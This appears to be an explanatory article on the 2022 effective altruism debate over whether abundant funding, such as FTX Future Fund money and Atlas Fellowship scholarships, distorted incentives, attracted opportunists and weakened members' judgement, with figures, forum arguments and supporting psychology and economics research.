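# The 2022 debate over whether abundant effective altruist funding distorted incentives

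## Effective altruist money in 2022 and who was paid with it

In the spring of 2022, members of the effective altruism movement argued publicly about how it was using its money. Over the previous few years, a handful of very rich donors had pledged billions of dollars to the movement's causes, and its organisations had begun to spend freely on the students and young professionals they hoped to recruit. Critics thought the spending looked bad, bought agreement and attracted opportunists. Defenders replied that the movement had more money than good uses for it, so holding back would do more harm than occasional waste. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and much of the expected money was lost. The argument resumed in December 2025, when effective altruists began to expect large donations from staff of the AI company Anthropic.

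Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most per unit of money or effort. Its early members mostly gave to charities working on global poverty. Many later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, for example by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. AI safety, which aims to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, became one of the main longtermist causes, but one participant roughly estimated that fewer than 500 people worked full time on its technical side. Longtermist funders therefore funded community building, the work of recruiting and supporting people through student groups, retreats, conferences, fellowships and shared offices. In AI safety, that often meant finding students who were good at mathematics or programming and paying for them to meet each other and hear the arguments about AI risk.

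### From a basement to billions

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's first organisations. *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) describes the office CEA rented in 2013 as a badly lit room in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, where about a dozen people worked and ate the same lunch of cheap baguettes and hummus every day. One early donor who saw it asked whether it was legal. Salaries began at £15,000 a year before tax, and CEA could pay them at first only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, all his savings. One of the first major donations was $10,000 from Julia Wise, a prison social worker, who gave a large part of her annual salary.

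By about 2020, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, had potential assets of $14 billion. FTX then added to the potential funding. MacAskill estimated that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was worth $24 billion. Bankman-Fried intended to give nearly all of it away, and other early FTX employees planned to donate too. MacAskill also mentioned Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and an unnamed billionaire who had set out to earn money to donate. He thought the sudden growth was less of a fluke than it looked and expected the total to keep rising, but he warned that crypto assets are hard to value and that the total could fall sharply, "especially if FTX crashes".

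MacAskill helped give away the money he described in the post. He was on the small team that ran the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking arm of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

### Pledged wealth and money granted

Very little of this wealth had been given away. MacAskill estimated that if donors spent only the return on their assets, at 5% a year after inflation, they would give about $2 billion a year, which implies total assets of about $40 billion. The Future Fund had announced it would give between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. MacAskill thought it might give $300 million, perhaps 30% of all the movement's giving that year. The whole movement was therefore giving about $1 billion a year, or 2.5% of its donors' estimated wealth. Even $300 million would have been $1.2 billion less than one year's return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried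 and his co-founder Gary Wang.

Both sides of the debate could cite accurate figures. Pledges to the movement came to tens of billions of dollars, which suggested an urgent need to spend, but the Future Fund rejected over 95% of the proposals in its first open call. Still, actual grants to longtermist projects rose steeply. A 2022 forum post, *FTX Future Fund and longtermism*, projected that Open Philanthropy would soon give about $1 billion a year. It assumed that a fifth of this would go to longtermist work and that other longtermist donors would add a fifth of that amount. Longtermist giving would then total about $240 million a year, and the Future Fund's minimum of $100 million would raise it by about two fifths in a single year. These are one forum member's round numbers, and the $240 million is a projection.

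Participants throughout the debate refer to the "funding bar", the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant, and the "last dollar", the one the funder spends at that bar. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, sets its bar relative to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. A bar of 8x means that a dollar must do at least eight times as much good as a dollar given in cash. A funding overhang exists when committed money exceeds what the available people and projects can use well. MacAskill wrote that even if GiveWell lowered its bar from 8x to 5x, it would still have more money than gaps to fill. He expected the problem to be worse in AI risk, the prevention of engineered pandemics and community building, because few or no organisations could use such sums.

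When effective altruists said they had an overhang, or more money than they could spend, they meant more than they could spend on projects that met a bar they had chosen. MacAskill also pointed out that the donors could have spent all their money on cash transfers, clean energy or computing power for the more safety-minded AI laboratories. Outsiders who heard the claim without that qualification, and knew that people still died of malaria, were understandably confused.

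### How the money reached individuals

*Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) gives the clearest list of the spending that people objected to. George Rosenfeld recalled that effective altruists at meetings a few years earlier had shared a discomfort about eating in expensive restaurants, given what the money could do for a good charity. By 2022, local groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to get people talking. Organisations told university groups that an all-expenses-paid retreat was among the most useful things they could run. A student who set up a longtermist group could be paid for their hours, fly to conferences and to cities where the movement had a base, and ask for nearly any other resource. Rosenfeld thought that no other student society could offer as much.

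Acquaintances had challenged Rosenfeld about several of these items: transatlantic flights to EA Global, the movement's main conference, and Airbnb weekends for students who were already privileged. Another item involved the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the FTX Foundation had announced a fellowship in October 2021 to support people on high-impact projects and build an effective altruist community on the islands. Rosenfeld believed most of this spending was probably worth the money and should continue. The worry was how it looked and how it affected people's judgement, which a good cost-benefit estimate does not address.

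Pay had risen too, at least in parts of the movement. One forum commenter complained that effective altruist organisations were advertising entry-level jobs at salaries that other nonprofits paid their chief executives. Another noted that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed several mid-level positions at $100,000 to $170,000, while Animal Charity Evaluators had only just raised its executive director's salary to about $94,000. AI safety organisations paid more partly because they compete with technology companies for staff.

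It is harder to say how much of the money was spent on individuals. By the middle of 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. Of these, 119 were for less than $50,000 each, totalling about $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million. The typical recipient was therefore a person or small project with a modest sum, but most of the money went to organisations. Organisations could pass their grants on as stipends, flights and scholarships, so the perks were not necessarily trivial. The fund's largest category by money was effective altruism itself, at $34 million, followed by pandemic preparedness at $30 million and AI at $20 million.

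### The Atlas Fellowship

The award that drew the most attention was the Atlas Fellowship, which Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder opened to applications in April 2022. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) offered about 100 students from around the world, in high school or aged 14 to 19, a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. The founders argued that many of the world's problems have too few talented people working on them, and that much of the talent "is stuck in high school", polishing applications to famous universities. They also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student they later accepted. When a reader objected that this would encourage inflated references, the organisers replied that nominations played no part in admissions and served only to spread the word.

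The EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry (2023) records $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. A hundred awards of $50,000 would use half of the total. Open Philanthropy classified its grant under growing the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks, which makes Atlas a community-building project, even though the public announcement was mostly about talent and ambition.

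The published terms of Atlas's $50,000 scholarship did not closely match either the critics' description of it as "no strings attached" or one founder's reply that the money was for educational purposes only. Atlas told winners to treat the award as professional development funding, for things such as travel, textbooks, technology, college tuition and living costs during an unpaid internship. If a student was under 18, Atlas would hold the after-tax money in a trust. At 18, the student could either request withdrawals each year, naming a purpose each time, and receive the remainder after finishing an undergraduate degree, or take the whole sum at once.

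The terms therefore set a broad purpose for the money but described no check on how a student spent a lump sum. One commenter noted that spending instructions would hardly restrain someone prepared to game the application. "No strings attached" was inaccurate because Atlas asked students to use the money for that purpose, but Atlas could do little to enforce this.

A fellow who later taught on the programme defended this looseness as the point of the award. Nearly every large scholarship has to go on tuition, whereas this one could pay for research, a small project or a tutor, which teenagers have few other ways to fund. Rosenfeld had reminded readers that about $5,000 given to the best global health charities statistically saves a life, so the money for each award could have saved about ten. The fellow responded that in a field of a few hundred researchers even a few extra recruits could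 be worth more, but conceded that nobody could tell for another five to ten years.

For the second year of the Atlas Fellowship, the organisers cut the award to $10,000 and ran an 11-day course, as *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023) announced. They closed the fellowship in November 2023, partly because the funding landscape had changed and because they had found that its programmes achieved less than they expected.

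### Young's post and the months that followed

Nathan Young, a regular writer on the EA Forum, opened the public discussion at the end of March 2022 with *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (Young, 2022). Young welcomed the money, thanked Bankman-Fried for it, accused nobody of wrongdoing, and admitted that most of the anxiety was probably irrational. Some of it was personal, because after several years of living on about $12,000 a year, Young found it surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as large, and sometimes felt that no funder willing to back such an applicant could be trusted. Young also feared that outsiders would come to see effective altruists as grifters who take money by pretending to share the funder's aims. Young found a joke then circulating, that anyone with a whim should apply to the Future Fund for it, funny but unhelpful, since it suggested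 that the fund would pay for anything.

Young had seen "little evidence" that the Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community building, had lowered their standards for mainline grants. But several people had contacted Young about money that the Future Fund had given them to hand out on their own judgement, and Young guessed that an average effective altruist could get $10,000 more easily than a year before. Young acknowledged that this might reflect Young's own connections more than the fund, and might be a good thing anyway. These were the impressions of one well-connected person who had not gone through any grants.

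The replies suggest that the unease was common. A commenter from a poor Italian family, who a year earlier could rarely afford to eat anywhere but a university canteen, was now thinking about a seven-figure budget and an office in central London. Young had also attached an online poll that groups people by how similarly they answer. At one point it split respondents into two groups, and 88% of one and 31% of the other agreed that the sudden abundance was a bit unnerving even if more money was not bad. The sample was small and self-selected, so the poll shows that there were two camps but gives little evidence of their size.

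The main dates run as follows.

- **Late February 2022:** the Future Fund launches and invites applications until 21 March.
- **End of March:** Young's post appears.
- **Early April:** Atlas opens applications. Within days a pseudonymous newcomer to the forum warns that people are learning to feign the right interests in order to win grants, and another post criticises the concentration of grantmaking in a few hands.
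- **12 April:** Rosenfeld publishes the post on appearances and judgement.
- **May:** MacAskill replies to the critics with a call for "judicious ambition". On 10 May the Future Fund publishes clarifications about how it makes grants, and on 14 May another forum member argues that the worst danger is grift.
- **June and July:** the argument moves on to salaries and the movement's public image.
- **November:** FTX collapses and files for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, announce their departure. The fund had committed about $160 million, less than 1% of the fortune that MacAskill had credited to Bankman-Fried in May.

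The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had republished MacAskill's post on its site as *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022). On 17 November it added a notice saying that it had until recently held up Bankman-Fried as a good example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and that "to say the least" it no longer did.

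## The objection that perks reward agreement and put off committed people

Rosenfeld opened *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* by conceding that its two worries might not justify changing much. Retreats and free flights can look self-serving, which drives away altruistic people who might have joined. They also give those who do join a personal reason to keep believing what the movement believes. The second problem can occur without the first, since a stipend that nobody outside the movement hears about can still bias the student who receives it.

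### People who see the spending and stay away

By April 2022 Rosenfeld was answering questions about money more often than the usual objections to effective altruism, such as whether anyone can really compare one charity with another. Committed members of local groups complained about the spending, as did a student who shared the movement's values and might otherwise have been more involved. These were not hostile critics, who would have found something to dislike anyway. If people who hate waste are the most likely to leave, the spending changes who is in the group as well as how many. Those who remain mind waste less and are less likely to object to expensive dinners.

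Rosenfeld worried especially that talk of surplus money might make people who arrive through global health or animal welfare leave the movement. Careful funders could not remove this risk alone, because one lavish project could attract headlines that reflected on everyone. Longtermists call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person decides the outcome because anyone can take the harmful step alone.

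Some commenters on Rosenfeld's post described similar experiences. One had been at a party where the hosts spent hundreds of pounds of the movement's money on food that mostly went to waste, and thought that seeing this early on would have made them much less likely to stay in the movement. Another had felt the same at a similar event, where a guest remarked that such habits alienate young members from poorer backgrounds. The commenter calebp answered that attracting one more person to longtermist work was worth so much that a few hundred pounds of food hardly mattered. A reader who also put longtermist causes first replied that they did not disagree with the substance of this remark but that it had made them fairly uncomfortable, a reaction close to what Rosenfeld feared.

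Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite reaction. When Hubinger first met effective altruists, it bothered him that they were reluctant to pay for retreats, student groups and salaries even when the cost-benefit case seemed strong. Many seemed to be acting the way they thought an altruistic person should, without working out what such a person would do. He would have found the community more serious if it had been more willing to spend. Hubinger did not claim to know which reaction was more common, only that both exist.

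Ryan Carey added that insiders might misjudge the balance because years of frugality had already filtered the membership, so people who dislike frugality were probably more common outside the movement. Ben West reported from hiring experience that more candidates asked why an important job did not pay far above market rates than asked why an altruistic employer paid so much. But job candidates are not a fair sample of idealistic students, and people disgusted by the salary may never apply. Rosenfeld's evidence was also limited, coming from a handful of conversations. Together, these accounts show that spending repels some altruists and reassures others, but not in what proportions.

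### Frugality as a costly signal

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, explained the problem differently in his reply to Rosenfeld. He said the movement had used frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that this signal no longer worked.

A costly signal is behaviour that shows commitment because insincere people find it harder to keep up. Someone who wants their money to reach a malaria charity loses fairly little by eating cheap lunches, since the savings go to the charity. Someone who only wants the friendships or the job gives up restaurant meals and gets nothing they value from the savings. Cheap lunches therefore deter pretenders as long as pretenders lose more by eating them than they gain from membership. In 2022 pretenders began to lose less and gain more, because groups stopped expecting cheap lunches and membership began to bring flights, stipends and salaries.

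Rosenfeld had similarly written that joining used to mean giving away a good part of one's income and defending ideas that most people find off-putting, so those who joined had probably thought hard about it. Zachary Brown, another commenter, argued that outsiders judging a group that calls itself altruistic will reasonably look for acts that selfish motives cannot explain equally well, and that accepting free travel is not such an act. He suggested giving some of the movement's prestige, such as a conference keynote, to people who had made exceptional sacrifices, instead of reserving nearly all of it for clever researchers.

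Members had also relied on unpaid work as a sign of commitment. A commenter using the name Ben Jamin remembered university organisers who worked long hours for no pay and little recognition, and by default trusted the typical new organiser a lot less. Manuel Allgaier, the director of EA Germany, was surprised, because community building still looked to him like hard work that paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere. Ben Jamin replied that the comparison was mostly about university groups, and that the new people were probably still worth having.

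Todd did not think the loss was entirely bad, because frugality had costs of its own:

- Groups refused purchases that were plainly worthwhile, such as a larger table at a student fair that would have brought in more sign-ups.
- People spent attention on small savings, or never considered expensive projects with a large possible payoff because they feared having to justify a failure.
- Guilt about spending led to burnout.
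- The expectation of sacrifice kept out people who wanted an ordinary middle-class family life, and people who had low incomes or dependants to support.

Todd still wanted another signal to replace it. He suggested a deep, nerdy interest in doing good, intense focus on the top priority, willingness to try unconventional projects that may well fail, and giving away 10% or more of one's income, which a person can do while living comfortably. Most of these are weaker signals than the original. As one reply pointed out, a person can nerd out endlessly without helping anybody. Chana Messinger argued that taking on risky projects is itself a sacrifice, since people who do so accept looking strange and giving up job security. Her argument holds less well when a funder pays the salary for a project both parties expect to fail, because the funder carries most of the risk. The 10% pledge is the only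 item on Todd's list that costs money and that an outsider can easily understand.

Another commenter, weeatquince, proposed changing the perks, for instance by donating $10 to a charity of the student's choice for each event they attended. The first such event weeatquince went to had offered free wine and a donation for each attendee. The donation attracted weeatquince, the wine attracted a friend, and only weeatquince stayed involved. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it illustrates how an offer can sort people by motive. Another commenter, Linch, objected that a donation from money already meant for charity would feel fake to people who care what difference it makes.

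### Paying a student to run a longtermist group

The second half of Rosenfeld's argument applies even if everyone involved means well. A first-year student reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's book introducing effective altruism, and looks for a way to get involved. Organisations offer to pay the student to run a longtermist group, a role that comes with flights and conferences. The student has not yet worked through the case for longtermism, and now stands to lose an income, the trips, some standing on campus and perhaps a circle of friends if the arguments turn out to be flawed. Rosenfeld asked how much time such a student would spend testing the core claims, and how likely they would be to leave if they were not quite sure.

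The argument applies to some perks more than others. Sceptics can accept a free dinner, but someone who comes to reject longtermism would find it awkward to keep a paid role promoting it. Rosenfeld wanted funders to make clear when grants did not depend on agreement, because recipients might otherwise feel an unspoken expectation to agree. Rosenfeld also noted that people who live on the movement's money may find it harder to publish criticism of how it is spent, out of loyalty or for fear of looking like hypocrites.

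As direct evidence, Rosenfeld cited conversations with several organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but worked on it anyway because of the funding. They are a slightly awkward example of motivated reasoning, the tendency to find good reasons for what one already wants to believe, because they knew they were unconvinced. The money had changed their work but not their beliefs, which makes them closer to people who feign agreement. Rosenfeld most needed to find students whom the offer of money had persuaded, but those students would sincerely say that the arguments had persuaded them.

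In many fields such a mistake would eventually show. If a charity hands out mosquito nets and malaria cases do not fall, its supporters have to explain why. A longtermist project might aim to lower the chance of human extinction by a tiny amount over a century, and no one can observe whether it has. Rosenfeld called longtermism the best-funded part of the movement and the part with the most complex philosophy and the weakest feedback. "Best-funded" describes what a student organiser was offered better than it describes total grants, since one forum member's projection that year put longtermist work at only a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money. The combination still makes errors hard to catch, because people have a strong reason to believe arguments that are hard to check, and no results to show them if they are wrong.

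Rosenfeld saw a possible safeguard in the grantmakers who set these incentives, who had years of experience and good research behind them. If they judged well, the incentives would encourage the right choices, but the movement's confidence would then depend on a few people. A student in the comments was choosing between internships and a plan to study independently, and found it hard to ignore that one internship paid £11,000 more than the alternatives. A commenter called Larks replied that the student should not ignore it, because pay is evidence of what donors and employers think is important. Another commenter, weeatquince, answered that the value of that evidence depends on how far one trusts a few big grantmakers. The same opinion may also be counted many times. If a hundred students take up AI safety partly because a funder pays for it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the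 funder's own opinion, but a newcomer will see a hundred apparently independent people who agree.

### What the psychology experiments support

Rosenfeld said research shows that financial incentives alter moral judgements, that people hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, and that judgement suffers when a lot of money is at stake. These descriptions match some well-known experiments, which support the claims to different degrees.

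The closest match for the claim about moral judgement is *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others’ Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014). Participants in its three experiments watched another person break a rule or cheat for gain. They generally judged the behaviour immoral, but were much more lenient when they gained from it themselves. A follow-up, *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others’ Behavior*, attributed the effect to changed feelings about the wrongdoer and found that people did not notice it in themselves. *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists regardless of cognitive resource availability* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) found the bias again in six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants. It did not depend on how much mental capacity people had to spare, so clever and attentive students have no obvious protection from it.

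In the follow-up, when participants only read about or imagined the wrongdoing, they judged it by norms rather than self-interest. This result supports Rosenfeld's argument less, because reading a philosophical argument is arguably more like reading about cheating than watching somebody cheat on one's behalf. The experiments therefore better support a narrower worry, that recipients will judge a generous funder too kindly, than the claim that stipends make people believe in longtermism.

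The classic source for the double standard is Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing, and Lord and colleagues reported that both then held their original views more strongly. Other researchers have since disputed that last finding. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reported that mixed evidence only infrequently makes moderate people more extreme, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argued that even unbiased people can move apart in this way. Rosenfeld's argument relies only on the unequal scrutiny, which has separate support. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation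 Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

This double standard doesn't depend on money, since unpaid longtermists and unpaid critics of longtermism would both apply it. Payment matters if it gets someone to adopt the view, after which ordinary bias can sustain it without further payment.

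The research on high stakes fits least well. In *Large stakes and big mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) paid people in the United States and India according to how well they did on various tasks. With some important exceptions, very large rewards made performance worse. But a free retreat does not depend on performance, and doing a task badly under pressure is different from coming to believe whatever pays. Together, the experiments make Rosenfeld's mechanism believable, particularly the part about people not noticing it, but they do not show how many student organisers it affected or how strongly. To learn that, someone would have to compare the beliefs of similar students with and without an offer of money.

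Given this uncertainty, Rosenfeld's remedies were mild and mostly left budgets unchanged. Groups could publish rough cost-benefit estimates for retreats and socials. Funders could stop advertising that people with money want to pay students to do something, and instead explain why the work matters and say that cost should not deter anyone from doing it. Everyone could book cheaper hotels and talk more about giving. Jonas Vollmer, one of the Atlas founders, worried that a frugal option would save less money than the extra time it took was worth, because most effective altruists already undervalued their time. Trevor Levin had seen organisers overvalue time instead. They rightly declined to spend half an hour of a meeting saving $10 on food, but then applied the same rule when a few hours of one person's work would have saved thousands of dollars.

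### Recruitment targets and the students who object

A month after Rosenfeld, Hawking (2022) described a similar loss of careful people but gave a different cause. *Bad omens in current community building* argued on 12 May that student groups were driving away the people the movement most needed by trying to produce as many "highly engaged EAs" as possible. Theo Hawking had known about effective altruism before university but found the local group off-putting. It offered walks with a committee member who would explain the ideas and give career advice, which felt to Hawking like a student religious society. Other students confidently described the group as a trick to get people to sign away their future income. A friend who joined an introductory course at another university raised objections when the organisers invited them. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built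 the later sessions on the claims he had disputed.

Hawking explained such cases with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximise it. Senior people wanted a larger movement that also reasoned well and worked together, but by the time this goal reached a second-year student, it had become an instruction to make people enthusiastic and count them at the end of the year. Organisers can count enthusiasts, but not the people who leave after one talk, let alone those who stay away because of a friend's story. Some organisers read from persuasive scripts and kept notes on private conversations in a customer database without asking permission. One admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

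Two imaginary newcomers show how the target could select for the wrong trait. Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and members of the alt-right. She does not expect to refute a practised argument on the spot, so she suspends judgement and asks questions. Bob feels aimless and hopes someone will tell him what to do. The opening session greatly impresses him, and he wants the ideas to be right, though he is not sure they are. An organiser who needs more highly engaged members will spend the evening with Bob. Any one such choice may be sensible, but organisers recruit future organisers, so small preferences for people like Bob add up. If the movement doubled every year, half its members would have less than a year's experience.

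Money plays a small part in *Bad omens in current community building*. Hawking mentions a surge in resources and worries that groups hand "significant resources" to leaders who have known about effective altruism for only a few months. Funding speeds up the process, but the scripts, the database and the neglect of Alice all follow from counting converts, and a volunteer group with no budget could do the same. Hawking does warn against offering people things they want in exchange for adopting the group's values, but the main example is respect and friendship, which cost nothing. Hawking accepts free pizza at a discussion, and even suggests offering pizza to people who dropped out of an introductory course if they will share their criticism. Cutting perks would therefore do little for Alice, just as removing the targets would do little for Rosenfeld's first-year student.

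James, of the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, gave the main reply. He agreed with Hawking's advice but doubted the explanation. He said most student leaders had only a few hours a week for the group, so they talked to people who already agreed, because arguing with a sceptic takes time and patience. He thought the measure was vague, and he had not met leaders who seemed to be working hard to maximise it. If he was right, student groups needed more resources, so that someone would have time to talk to Alice. He said heavy pressure from funders to produce highly engaged members would be "super bad", and asked for examples that contradicted his impression.

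Other commenters questioned the evidence. One called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation", since anyone could as easily invent a sharp sceptic who joins the group and a drifter who chooses another society. A Cambridge organiser had overheard about ten groups of three people calling effective altruism a cult at a freshers' fair, out of perhaps two or three thousand people who passed. The commenter who objected to Alice and Bob did not want to change course over a few sarcastic teenagers. Another commenter on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* had seen discussions of over 100 candidates for jobs or funding, and reported that how a person thinks nearly always mattered more than how committed they were. Someone replied, based on about five cases, that the standard seemed looser for community-building jobs, where friendliness and productivity stood out. If so, the movement would have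 screened the people who meet newcomers first the least for careful thinking.

Some evidence of numerical expectations appeared the following month. *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups create value* (2022) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism expected each campus specialist, a paid organiser at a university, to produce about ten people a year who would go on to high-impact careers. This does not prove that organisers steered their conversations to meet that expectation. By 2023 the general danger was no longer controversial. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, the written version of a talk at one of the movement's own conferences, warned that overzealous groups can turn away talented people and damage their members' reasoning.

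### The 2026 critique of growth

*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) later answered James's question about pressure from funders from first-hand experience. hbesceli worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism twice, most recently until March 2026, and managed its Community Building Grants programme from 2018 to 2021. The programme evaluated grants and decided whether to renew them mainly using case studies of group members who had gone on to jobs that might do a lot of good. The organisers who depended on these grants often gave the same members one-to-one career advice. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, and compares the organisers to a university careers adviser who keeps the job only if students choose particular professions.

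In their 2022 complaints, Hawking blamed a target and Rosenfeld blamed money. This programme combined the two, because an organiser's money depended on meeting something like a target. The arrangement began well before the Future Fund existed, so FTX's billions were not needed to create the incentive. hbesceli found it hard to say what effect it had, and thought, but was not sure, that such evaluation was still fairly common.

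More broadly, hbesceli argues that effective altruism is dying as an open question about how to do the most good, even if its membership grows. The Centre describes growth as the basis for reviving the movement. hbesceli replied that designing a funnel to deliver people to known careers means deciding how to do the most good before asking them the question. People who share the principles but doubt the usual conclusions seem less committed, look like weaker candidates and drift away. Those who complete the funnel have little reason to stay. None of the long-standing effective altruists hbesceli knew belonged to a local group. Much of this evidence is personal impression, and the post also relies on a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called effective altruism an ideology.

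Jessica McCurdy, who leads the Centre's work on growth, answered that asking questions helps no one unless somebody acts on them, and that every measure has drawbacks but some measure is needed to see whether people are acting. Tristan Katz compared organisers to science teachers, who explain how cells work and still encourage students to question things. When another commenter asked whether the movement's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology, Katz settled on economics or conservation biology as a better comparison. How much confidence the answers deserve is a large part of the disagreement. Leading people towards the movement's conclusions does less harm the more reliable those conclusions are, but the harm Rosenfeld and Hawking described is that people stop checking how reliable they are. Richard Chappell, who was more optimistic about the movement, pointed out that if effective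 altruism works well, the growth it forgoes by holding back is a very large loss.

Richard Ngo thought the rest of the movement might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's vacancies were a tiny share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends. Michael Dickens did not think Anthropic was the movement's cultural centre yet, but expected it could become so if its staff came to provide most of the movement's money.

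McCurdy asked for data showing where growth had damaged the community, but little was available. James Herbert pointed to the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction had held steady, although people who had joined earlier were less satisfied than newer members. Another commenter noted that the Centre's growth strategy dates from the second half of 2024 or later, so its effects would not yet have appeared. A survey of members is also unlikely to reach people like Alice, who left after the first session.

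## The objection that easy money attracts opportunists and destroys trust

While Rosenfeld and Hawking worried about how the movement's spending and recruitment affected sincere people, other writers that spring worried that people would pretend to share its aims to get grants. CitizenTen, a pseudonymous newcomer to the EA Forum, expected weaker grants, while the programmer Ben Kuhn thought opportunists could end up taking nearly everything.

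### Reports of feigned interest

In April 2022, CitizenTen wrote in *The Vultures Are Circling* that they personally knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants. CitizenTen mostly approved, because they thought ordinary institutions avoid risk too much. But people online were telling each other that they had won money by pretending to care about a cause, and CitizenTen had heard of group chats devoted to gaming the application process. CitizenTen warned that as more applicants worked out what grantmakers wanted to see, the grants would do less good and produce fewer of the rare large successes that justified taking risks.

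CitizenTen offered no remedy, but warned against three:

- **Stricter funding.** The reasons for making high-risk grants had not changed, and funders who retreated from them would become like every other cautious institution.
- **Tests of commitment.** Making people prove that they agreed with the movement would drive some away and discourage the rest from disagreeing.
- **Fewer grants to young people.** Large unsupervised payments to 16-year-olds were a bad news story waiting to happen, but refusing them would waste talent. Alexander Hamilton, the post pointed out, was running a business at that age.

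When a reader asked how common the pretence was and what the evidence was, CitizenTen answered that it was "not yet very common at all", that sincere applicants still far outnumbered the others, and that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations. The post is therefore a forecast based on rumours. Even a false rumour of easy money can attract opportunists, which matters here because someone who boasts online of winning $10,000 by pretending may be exaggerating, and the Future Fund turned down nearly all the proposals in its open call. Another reader complained that the post itself advertised the opportunity it warned of, and CitizenTen conceded the point.

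### How a better-known offer weakens the same filter

CitizenTen also wrote that the "false positive rate" would keep rising however good the interviews were. Strictly speaking, that rate could stay the same, since interviewers could go on catching the same proportion of opportunists, but if more opportunists apply, they will make up a larger share of the people accepted. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer disproportionately attracts the people whom the offerer least wants and cannot tell apart from the rest.

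Suppose 1,000 people apply to a funder whose reviewers approve 20% of sincere applicants and 10% of opportunists.

| Opportunists among the applicants | Sincere people funded | Opportunists funded | Opportunists' share of those funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 190 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 500 (50%) | 100 | 50 | 33.3% |

The reviewers are equally good in both cases, halving the odds that a person is an opportunist from 1:19 to 1:38 in the first and from 1:1 to 1:2 in the second. To keep opportunists at 2.6% of those approved when they make up half the applicants, the reviewers could approve only about one opportunist in 190 while still approving a fifth of the sincere applicants, and few interviews are that accurate.

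The harm opportunists do depends on how scarce money is. Suppose 950 opportunists apply alongside the 950 sincere people from the first case, and the reviewers approve 190 sincere people and 95 opportunists. A rich funder can pay all 285 and loses only the money that goes to the opportunists. A funder that can afford only 195 grants, and picks at random among those approved, will turn away 60 of the sincere people on average. Abundant funding therefore makes bad grants more likely but reduces the harm each one does.

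The filter can also get worse. If opportunists learn to write applications that reviewers approve 20% of the time, their share of the grants will equal their share of the applicants, and the funder will have learned nothing about motive from the review. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a similar effect among freelance programmers, comparing written job applications on Freelancer.com before and after AI systems could write them. Before, employers preferred applications tailored to the job, and rightly, because tailoring took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the work. Afterwards, that preference weakened sharply, and a tailored application no longer predicted success. In a simulated market where applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14%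 more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on the same platform. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs instead. Both papers are about ability, so they can't show how many grant applicants feign altruism, but they support the idea that selection gets worse when weaker candidates can easily copy stronger ones. The losses were moderate, however, with the total gains to workers and employers falling by about 1% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Relying on past jobs is also a problem for a movement that wants to fund unproven young people, who have none.

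### Kuhn's prediction of nearly 100% grift

Kuhn argued on 14 May 2022 that the movement had overlooked its biggest risk, grift. MacAskill and Rosenfeld had discussed how spending looked and how it could bias well-meaning people. Kuhn expected that, without countermeasures, the share of money taken by grifters would settle "closer to 100%". He was responding to the argument that grift is tolerable because losing half the money would only halve the good the movement does, a small loss when the best projects are many times better than typical ones.

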